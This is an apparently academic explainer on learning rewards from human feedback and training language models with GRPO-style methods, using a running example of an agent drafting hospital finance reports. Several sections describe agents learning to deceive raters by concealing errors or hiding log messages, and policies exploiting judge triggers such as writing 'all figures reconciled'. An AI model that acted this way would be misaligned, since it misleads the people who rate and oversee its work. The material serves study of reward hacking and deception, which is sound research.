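| Data | Changes that leave the data the same |
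|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Potential shaping that leaves every total unchanged |
| Bradley–Terry choices between complete runs | Potential shaping that adds the same constant to every total |
| Bradley–Terry choices between extracts of any length | None |
| Error-free choices between extracts of any length | Multiplying by a positive number; in some environments, also uneven stretching that keeps the order and sign of rewards |
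| Choices between gambles over complete runs | Multiplying by a positive number; potential shaping that adds the same constant to every total |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes Boltzmann errors | Any potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the expert goes |

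Most of these sources are good enough if the agent only has to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free choices are an exception because they reveal only a ranking, which is not enough for choosing between gambles. Noisy choices also reveal how large the differences in utility are.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the errors. Suppose 80 per cent of directors choose A over B and 98 per cent choose A over D. The gap in utility between A and D is then 2.8 times the gap between A and B under the Bradley–Terry model, but 2.4 times if the errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose also that a set of instructions leads to A 62 per cent of the time and to D otherwise. Getting B for certain has a higher expected utility than this gamble under the Bradley–Terry model, but a lower one under the normal model. Asking directors to choose between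 B and D would help to show which model is right, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 92 per cent will choose B and the normal model predicts 89 per cent.

The table's most favourable entry, for extracts of any length, also requires comparisons between extracts of different lengths, but developers usually show people pairs of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then changes no comparison. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the report is finished. A learned reward of +1 for every step fits the equal-length pairs just as well, but an agent that maximises it will never finish.

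Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on the sum of rewards can fail to identify the best policy in two cases, when runs vary in length and when people make no errors. Choices based on regret, their alternative model, do identify it. Under the sum-of-rewards model, developers can fix the first problem by including some pairs of unequal length.

A reward function that is good enough in one environment can be useless in another. Suppose an expert at one hospital demonstrates how often to request a ledger from the accounts office. Half the requests bring back the current ledger and half bring back last year's. The director's true rewards for these results are 2 and 0, which average 1. A learned reward of 0 for the current ledger and 2 for the old one has the same average, so it fits the demonstrations equally well. At another hospital, 90 per cent of requests bring back the current ledger.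 The true average there is 1.8, but the learned average is 0.2, so the agent may stop requesting the ledger.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a data source cannot detect such movements of reward, the learned reward can take any average value for actions whose effects differ in the new environment. In this example, the director could correct the error by comparing a run that found the current ledger with a run that found the old one. Combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each detects some change that the other misses. Most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues studied miss similar changes within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

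*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots from comparisons and treats the true reward as a latent utility. It claims only to learn one of the reward functions that would produce the same comparisons. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. One can check by fitting the proxy several times from different starting points. The ambiguity matters if the fitted versions predict the director's choices equally well but recommend different actions.

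### A wrong model of the person

All these results assume that we know how people's choices depend on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could work out both what people want and how their choices depend on it from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p, the planner, is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The learner knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation, and looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

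Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. A director who approves report D, which contains last year's totals, may want accurate totals but be careless, may not care about the totals, or may want them to be wrong. Even knowing what the director would do in every other situation would not tell us which of these is true.

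In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. If she wants money, she is relying on the odds. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she is treating his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The call is rational under both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

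Preferring the simplest explanation will tend to favour useless explanations over a realistic account of someone's values and biases, which needs a lot of extra detail. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to generate π, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Some useless explanations have programs hardly longer than that, such as the explanation that the person values doing exactly what they do and nothing else.

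We also cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If a planner p with reward function R fits the behaviour, so does the reward function −R with a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The second explanation is only a few symbols longer than the first.

The result about opposite values is more secure than the claim that a realistic account must be more complex. That claim rests on informal arguments, such as how much detail it takes to describe a bias precisely and how much people disagree about what is rational. Both results also assume a reasonable programming language, because program length depends on the language, but the result about opposite values needs little more than one in which negation is short to write.

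Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may still be solvable. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

For the director, one such assumption is that choices made after an afternoon with the ledgers reflect U* better than choices made in five minutes. The choices themselves can't prove this, but few finance directors would dispute it. Comparing the two sets of choices also lets us detect the problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, carelessness lowers β, which moves the shares towards 50 per cent but never past it. If 60 per cent of directors choose D over A after five minutes and only 5 per cent do after an afternoon, no single U* can explain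 both results, whatever the values of β. Under the assumption, we should then rely on the longer reviews.

Asking people what they want also requires assumptions, because speaking is behaviour too and we have to assume they mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a decision was made could help. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it computes the odds from its cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

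In practice, developers assume a model of the person and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how close it has to be. The problem is manageable if a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function, but may be insurmountable if it can lead to a very wrong one. They derive exact conditions for how far people's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. Those models usually assume, for example, that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. They also cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

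A small error in the choice model can greatly distort the fitted utilities. Suppose report E contains an invented figure and lies 10 units below A on the Bradley–Terry scale, while report F would bankrupt the hospital group and lies 20 units below A. Under the formula, about 1 director in 22,000 would choose E over A, and almost nobody would choose F. But suppose that 1 choice in 25 is a random click. Then about 2 per cent of directors will choose the worse report in either comparison, and the fitted gap is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9 for both. The proxy still ranks A first, but it scores bankruptcy as no worse than an invented figure.

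This mistake would show if directors also compared E with F. About 98 per cent would choose E, which again gives a gap of 3.9. The gap between A and F should then be 7.8, the sum of the other two, but their direct comparison gives 3.9. Allowing for random clicks in the model would remove the contradiction but would not recover the gaps of 10 and 20, because both still produce almost the same choices. To recover them, directors would have to compare A, E and F with reports of intermediate quality.

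People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees a person's choices but not how satisfying the results were, and compares two models of how the person learns.

In the first model, the person can learn by any method, as long as their average loss from not choosing the best option falls to zero over time. The observer can then do well by always predicting that the person's latest choice is their best option. In the simplest setting, if the person's total loss stays below some limit, the observer's total loss exceeds that limit by at most 1. But no observer can be sure of learning the sizes of the utilities, because the person might settle on the best option without ever showing how much better it is than the others.

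In the second model, the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward), and these estimates approach the true rewards. The person still sometimes chooses worse options, so an observer who counts the choices can also learn how much worse those options are.

Suppose the director orders forty-page reports in spring but ten-page reports by autumn. A model that assumes fixed preferences and a constant error rate would treat all these orders as equally good evidence. If the director was learning, the later orders deserve more weight. But the same orders could come from a director whose needs changed, or whom the agent persuaded to accept less. Asking the director would help distinguish these cases, if they know the answer and give it honestly.

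### What the stakeholder does not see

Careful and honest feedback can still be misleading if part of the agent's work is hidden. Suppose an agent cannot get one figure to match the ledger. If it discloses the error, the director rates the report 0.5, which is what the report is worth. If it conceals the error, the director rates the report 0.8, although the report is worth only 0.2. An agent trained on these ratings will learn to conceal errors, and each time it does, the director will get a report worth 0.3 less than one that disclosed the error.

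Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this by assuming that people judge what they see according to their beliefs about what they don't see. If s is what really happened and o(s) is the part that the person observes, the person's rating is

U_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · U*(s′),

where B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability the person gives to s′ after observing o(s). The sum runs over everything that could have happened. In the example, suppose that a report without errors is worth 0.9 and that the director thinks six out of seven reports that look clean really are. The rating for a clean-looking report is then (6/7) × 0.9 + (1/7) × 0.2 = 0.8.

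This belief may well be correct when training starts. But training rewards concealment, so hidden errors become more common and the director's belief becomes too optimistic. Disclosure would earn a higher rating only if the director thought that more than four in seven clean-looking reports contained a hidden error. Lang and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

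They distinguish two ways in which training can go wrong. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overrates an agent's work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate it. Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and the average rating are both higher than under a reference policy, here the truly best one. The concealed error is an example. Overjustification means that E⁻ and the true utility are both lower than under the reference policy, because the agent spends too much effort on making its work look good. Suppose the director rates a plain report at 0.6 although it is worth 0.9. Adding forty pages of workings convinces the director but makes the report tedious to use, so its rating rises to 0.8 and its true utility falls to 0.8. Training will favour the longer report because its rating is higher.

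Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the best policy according to the ratings is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not get the highest rating. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. The reason is simple. For any policy,

average rating = average true utility + E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that training selects has a higher average rating but a lower true utility than the truly best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, so its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

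Their main example is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log, and that can hide error messages by redirecting them. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the person has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. In small simulations, the agent learned to hide errors when the person's suspicion was below a threshold, which was exactly where the theory predicted. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person was too suspicious of silent logs, the agent learned to produce long logs the person did not want to read.

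Including the person's beliefs in the model used for fitting may not be enough to recover the true utility, even if we know those beliefs exactly. From the ratings of clean-looking reports, we can learn only the average, (6/7) × (value of a clean report) + (1/7) × (value of a concealed error) = 0.8. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 satisfy this equation, but so do values of about 0.77 and 1, which would make concealing an error the agent's best option. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about the utility function the ambiguity. They show that it consists of all the changes to the utility function that a reward for each state could produce and that average to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes.

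In some tasks there is no such ambiguity, because the reward for a state must be the same in every run that passes through it. In four simulated cases where standard training failed, including the person's beliefs led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that case. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred utility.

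Outside such simulations, it is very hard to write down what a person believes about everything they cannot see. A more practical solution is to combine many quick ratings with a few slower ones based on full information. If an auditor checks some clean-looking reports against the ledger before the director rates them, the ratings will directly show that a concealed error is worth 0.2. The drop in ratings once the director knew the facts would also expose the problem.

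In the model, what the person sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent tells them. The model therefore leaves out the danger that an agent can influence the director's beliefs directly, for example by writing "all figures reconciled" in a covering note.

### Stakeholders who disagree

So far we have considered one person with one utility function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The most common example is who gave the feedback. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant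 less often, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose 60 per cent of the hospital group's stakeholders favour report A over report B by 3 units, and 40 per cent favour B by 5 units, on a scale where β is 1. The average advantage of A is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so B has the higher average utility. But the share of choices that go to A is

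0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.574.

A reward model fitted to these choices puts A ahead by ln(0.574/0.426) = 0.3. The minority's stronger preference hardly affects this estimate, because someone who already chooses B almost every time cannot choose it much more often. If all stakeholders favoured A by 0.3, A's share would also be 57.4 per cent, so even more choices of the same kind would not show whether the population is better off with A or B.

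Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two options and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model ranks them by Borda count, which scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average. The ranking of two reports can therefore depend on whether a third is included. Suppose 60 per cent of stakeholders rank the reports A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes when comparing them. If the data contain only A and B, the model ranks A first. If C is included, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, because everyone prefers B to C. The model then ranks B first, even though no stakeholder's preferences have changed.

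This also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's share of wins falls to 40 per cent and A comes first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the options' average utilities from pooled comparisons alone. Fitting does recover it if the differences between people amount to well-behaved random noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every option.

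They therefore propose a way to detect hidden context. A distributional reward model gives each output a range of scores instead of a single one, and

r² = (variance of the average scores) / (variance of the average scores + average variance within the ranges).

If r² is low, much of the variation in people's judgments comes from something missing from the model's input. One test of this used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others had chosen the less harmful one. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels to distinguish them.

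They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious version in the last row scores each response near the bottom of its range.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
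| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model trained on the same data, with little loss of helpfulness. But a low r² doesn't show why judgments vary, because careless annotators lower it just as people with different values do. A cautious score also gives great influence to whoever objects most strongly, which helped prevent jailbreaks but would let a small group block almost anything.

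How bad can the result of pooling be? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. If each person makes only one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

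With β at 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average. Suppose 91 per cent of people value A at 0.04 and B at 0, while 9 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 50.1 per cent of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.036, against 0.09 for B, so choosing A comes close to this limit. In the 60–40 example, dividing the utilities by 5 to fit the scale gives averages of 0.36 for A and 0.40 for B, so choosing A loses only a tenth of the best average.

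Gölz and colleagues also find that distortion grows at least in proportion to β under the standard method of fitting one reward model. If the trained policy must also stay close to a reference policy, distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can be unlimited if the two outputs in each comparison are not drawn independently.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't fit a reward model. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy close enough to the reference. Its distortion is about β/2 in every setting studied, which is as good as the lower limit allows. It would still choose A in both of the examples above, because A wins more than half of the comparisons, but its advantage is that it never does much worse than it does in these examples.

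Another approach is to make an assumption about how people differ. To estimate a population's average utility, Aouad and colleagues choose the utility function that mispredicts the fewest individual choices, instead of minimising the usual log loss. Their sign estimator therefore depends on which option the majority chose, not on how large the majority was. They prove that it recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under symmetry, two options with the same average utility each win half of the comparisons, so raising the average of one gives it a majority.

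In their experiment, a language model simulated 200 people, using profiles based on real people's survey answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard method ranked about 13 per cent of pairs differently from the population's average utility, and the sign estimator less than 8 per cent. The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some asymmetry. The 60–40 example is too asymmetric, with the larger group 3.2 units above the average and the smaller group 4.8 units below, and the sign estimator chooses A because A has a majority.

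The most direct solution is to collect data on how strongly each person feels. Developers can record who made each choice and ask that person many questions. As Gölz and colleagues note, enough independent choices between the same options would reveal each person's utilities, and averaging these across people would put B ahead by 0.2. But a person who favours B by 5 units chooses it 99.3 per cent of the time, and one who favours it by 4 units 98.2 per cent, so distinguishing them takes hundreds of answers. People also remember their earlier answers, so the answers are not independent. Comparisons with reports of intermediate quality would be more informative.

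Developers could also ask people for scores instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores by least squares recovers the average utility even when the context is hidden. In the 60–40 example, the average scores would correctly favour B, as long as one point represents the same amount of utility for everyone.

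## Turning the proxy into rewards for individual samples

A proxy utility gives every report a score, but a score alone doesn't determine how to change a model's weights. Policy-gradient methods sample outputs from the model, score each one, and adjust the weights so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. This process loses some of the information in the proxy, and errors in individual scores can add up.

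### From scores to changes in the weights

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. For any output y, calculus supplies the direction in weight space that raises log π(y|x) fastest, written ∇log π(y|x). Training combines these directions for the sampled outputs:

change in weights ∝ A₁∇log π(y₁|x) + A₂∇log π(y₂|x) + …

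The advantage Aᵢ is how much better output i did than expected. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several outputs for the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

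Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the agent drafts reports A, B, C and D as one group, and the rewards equal their true utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.286, so the advantages are 1.31, 0.26, −0.09 and −1.49. Training makes A much more likely and D much less likely. It also makes C slightly less likely, even though C is usable, because its reward is below the group mean. If the rewards instead come from proxy P2, which scored B above A, the advantages of A and B are 0.73 and 0.93, so training reinforces B more than A even though A has the higher true utility.

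Developers often take several training steps on the same drafts, although the model changes after the first step. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the draft. A rule called clipping stops a token from contributing once this ratio has moved by more than a set amount, such as 20 per cent, in the direction that the advantage favours.

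Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Masters and colleagues use to train the manager in ARCANE, keeps the same advantages but computes one ratio for the whole output:

s = (π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/number of tokens).

If each token in a 1,000-token output becomes 1 per cent more likely, the whole output becomes about 21,000 times more likely. The exponent brings the ratio back to 1.01. *HISPO* (2026) cites the instability of token-by-token ratios in long outputs as the reason for this change.

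In ARCANE, the samples are the manager's rubrics, and each rubric's reward depends on the single output a worker produced under it. A mediocre rubric can therefore receive a high advantage because the worker happened to produce a good output.

In Masters and colleagues' pseudocode, the penalty for asking questions has no effect on the advantages. Every rubric in a group follows the same dialogue, so every reward contains the same penalty, say 0.25, and subtracting the mean removes it. The penalty could train the manager to ask fewer questions only if a group contained different dialogues.

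### What normalising removes

Dividing all four rewards by ten gives 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01, but leaves the advantages unchanged. This invariance is convenient when different tasks use different scales, but it discards information about how much each choice matters. The choice between the best and worst annual report might be worth ten times as much to the director as the choice between two canteen notices, but training would give both equal weight.

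Normalising also magnifies small, meaningless differences. Suppose the agent submits report D four times, and the language model judging its tone gives it 10, 6, 10 and 6 points. The rewards are 0.80, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.76, and the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. These advantages are nearly as large as those for the real differences between A and D, even though the four files are identical.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the size of the effect depends on how often the model succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO gives a small improvement in a task's success rate p a weight of

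1/√(p(1 − p)).

The weight is 2 for a task the model solves half the time, and about 10 for a task it solves 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the bias by leaving out the division, so that improvements on all tasks get equal weight. Extra weight on rare successes may be useful, since the model can learn from them something it can't yet do reliably, but extra weight on tasks it almost always gets right is harder to justify.

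The same paper criticises GRPO for dividing each output's contribution by its length. Each token in a bad 2,000-token report then receives half the penalty of a token in an equally bad 1,000-token report, which may be one reason outputs grow longer during training.

Small groups add a further distortion. If the outputs in a group all fail or all succeed, their advantages are zero, so the model learns only from mixed groups. For a task with a 10 per cent success rate and groups of four, a successful output in a mixed group has an average advantage of about 1.5, whereas it would be 3 if GRPO used the true success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this kind of underestimate affects correct answers on hard tasks in general, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct it.

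None of these variants accounts for how important a task is. Without the division, a task marked out of 100 outweighs one marked out of 1 only because of its scale. With the division, every task with mixed results has about the same influence on training. Masters and colleagues restore some task-level information by training again on the tasks with the lowest average rewards, but those tasks may not be the most important. Developers who know how much each task matters can multiply its advantages by a weight, which the director would have to supply.

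### Random errors in single rewards

Now suppose that the reward is 1 if a checker finds a report's totals correct and 0 if not, and that the checker makes mistakes. Write r* for the reward a perfect checker would give. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the chance that the checker passes a correct report, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the chance that it passes an incorrect one. If its mistakes depend on nothing except whether the report is correct, the average reward is TPR for correct reports and FPR for incorrect ones. One formula covers both cases:

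average r = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r*.

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant FPR and leaves the signal from a perfect checker multiplied by J = TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index. A checker that passes 90 per cent of correct reports and 20 per cent of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7, so on average it gives the same signal as a perfect checker at 70 per cent of the strength.

A checker can have high accuracy and still give the model nothing to learn from. If nine reports in ten are correct, a checker that passes every report has a J of zero but is right 90 per cent of the time.

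Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this implies for GRPO. After dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average gap in advantage between good and bad outputs is J/σ. If b is the share of bad outputs and η is the learning rate, b changes over time at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)².

Training eliminates bad outputs if J is positive and makes them dominate if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. The formula also implies that a model that never produces a good output (b = 1) cannot learn to produce one, because training has no good outputs to reinforce.

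Their title refers to the conclusion that, while J stays positive, noise affects the rate of learning but not its final result. The difference in rate can be large. With a perfect checker, b eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but if the checker ever rejects correct outputs, b shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes about a hundred times as much training instead of ten times. Near the end, almost all outputs are good, so a perfect checker's rewards barely vary and dividing by σ magnifies the rare failures. False rejections keep σ from shrinking, which limits this magnification.

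Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But because real training stops after a fixed budget, the type of error matters as well as J. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes.

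A penalty for leaving the reference policy can make the loss permanent. If rewards are not normalised, multiplying them by J has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's weight β by J. Suppose half of the reference policy's reports are correct and β is 0.5. The best policy under a perfect checker gets 88 per cent of reports right, but under a checker with a J of 0.5 it gets only 73 per cent right, however long training lasts.

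Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others using the correct test results. For a chosen share of groups, they flipped every test result between pass and fail. Before training, the model scored 0.487. The scores below are the best from each run, averaged over three to six runs.

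| Groups flipped | J | Best score | Share of the clean improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 27% |

With up to 20 per cent noise, the differences from clean training are too small to distinguish from chance, though with so few runs the true loss at 20 per cent could be as much as 2 points. The theory predicts no learning at 50 per cent noise, but the model still improved because Plesner and colleagues left one part of the reward uncorrupted, a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code.

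Flipping whole groups is also a mild form of noise, because it reverses every advantage in the affected groups but leaves the comparisons in all the others intact. Noise of 10 per cent lowered the best score to 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of individual programs, and to 0.854 when they flipped individual tests. The average reward for each program was the same in all three cases, so the error rate alone does not determine the damage. These comparisons are based on only two runs each.

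Other results fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark despite wrong rewards on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent of rewards flipped, although under the theory a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. Clipping may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Models from other families improved little or got worse, so a good result with one Qwen model is weak evidence that a reward is informative.

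If the error rates are known, developers can undo the scaling by replacing each reward with (r − FPR)/J, whose average equals r*. They have to do this after normalising, which would otherwise cancel the correction. The correction makes individual rewards noisier as J approaches zero, and it assumes the checker's mistakes are random.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. An error is random if equally correct outputs have the same chance of receiving it, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the output, such as its format or a particular phrase. A policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers a systematic error, but random errors have no such feature to learn.

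Suppose a judge is perfect except that it passes any report whose covering note contains the phrase "all figures reconciled". The task is hard, so only 2 reports in 100 are correct, and 1 in 100 happens to have the phrase. The judge's false-positive rate is about 1 per cent and its J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But a report with the phrase always passes, while one without it passes only 2 per cent of the time, so training will make the phrase more common. Once every report contains it, the false-positive rate is 100 per cent and J is zero.

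On an easier task, where 90 of 100 reports are correct from the start, the phrase raises the chance of passing only from 90 to 100 per cent. The incentive to use it is therefore much weaker, and it shrinks as honest work improves.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues that found this pattern in arithmetic problems. With a clean checker, the model got 85.6 per cent right. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When the trigger was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because solving the problem earned more reward. The loss of accuracy depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training.

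A systematic error is less dangerous if the policy can't exploit it to earn reward. Wrong answer keys are an example, because the model can't tell which keys are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, replacing 10 per cent of the keys with the model's own wrong answers lowered performance by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model began answering in Chinese. If a checker couldn't open PDFs, the hospital's agent would similarly learn to submit DOCX files, which would do no harm if the director doesn't mind.

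Different types of checker make different errors. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model passed 33.6 per cent of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. Either checker would be good enough to learn from if its errors were random, but a language model's false passes often have triggers that a policy can find, and some training runs have collapsed into empty or meaningless outputs as a result.

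The director's agent needs judgments about tone and advice, which fixed rules can't provide, so this risk is hard to avoid. Measuring the judge's errors before training is only partly informative, because it covers only the outputs the model produces at that point. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also note that the evidence is narrow, because of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model and none examined long agent tasks.

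### Accurate scores that barely differ

A proxy can rank every report correctly and still provide a weak training signal. Suppose it scores A, B, C and D at 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. If training subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, A's advantage is 0.0015, whereas the true utilities would give it 0.375. Training still reinforces A, but 250 times more weakly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores over outputs that the current policy produces. For a given task, this equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs. They prove that the training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

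(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum ten times as long. Ranking accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. The paper also proves, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores a good output much higher than everything else.

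In their experiments, they treated a high-quality reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several substitutes for it. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs of the model's own outputs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons of the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned from comparisons of outputs in a public dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
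| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| The true reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the learned models lost their advantage and the true reward could start to fall.

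Across the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, since one of the rewards was built to be accurate but have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance alone is not enough, because a reward model that strongly prefers the wrong outputs also has high variance.

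Dividing by the group's standard deviation solves the problem only if the scores are exact. It turns scores between 0.500 and 0.503 into advantages of ordinary size, but it magnifies any noise by the same factor. If the judge of tone varies by 0.04 from one run to the next, that noise swamps a difference of 0.003. A proxy for training therefore has to separate the policy's actual outputs by more than the proxy's noise.

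Variance also depends on the policy. A rubric that only checks for a valid file and the required sections may distinguish well between a beginner's drafts but give every draft from a competent agent full marks. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one differed between language models.

### Credit within a long task

An agent might take forty steps to produce report D and ruin it with just one, opening last year's ledger. GRPO and GSPO give all the tokens in an output the same advantage, so training also discourages the sound analysis and clear recommendations that followed. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps to reward.

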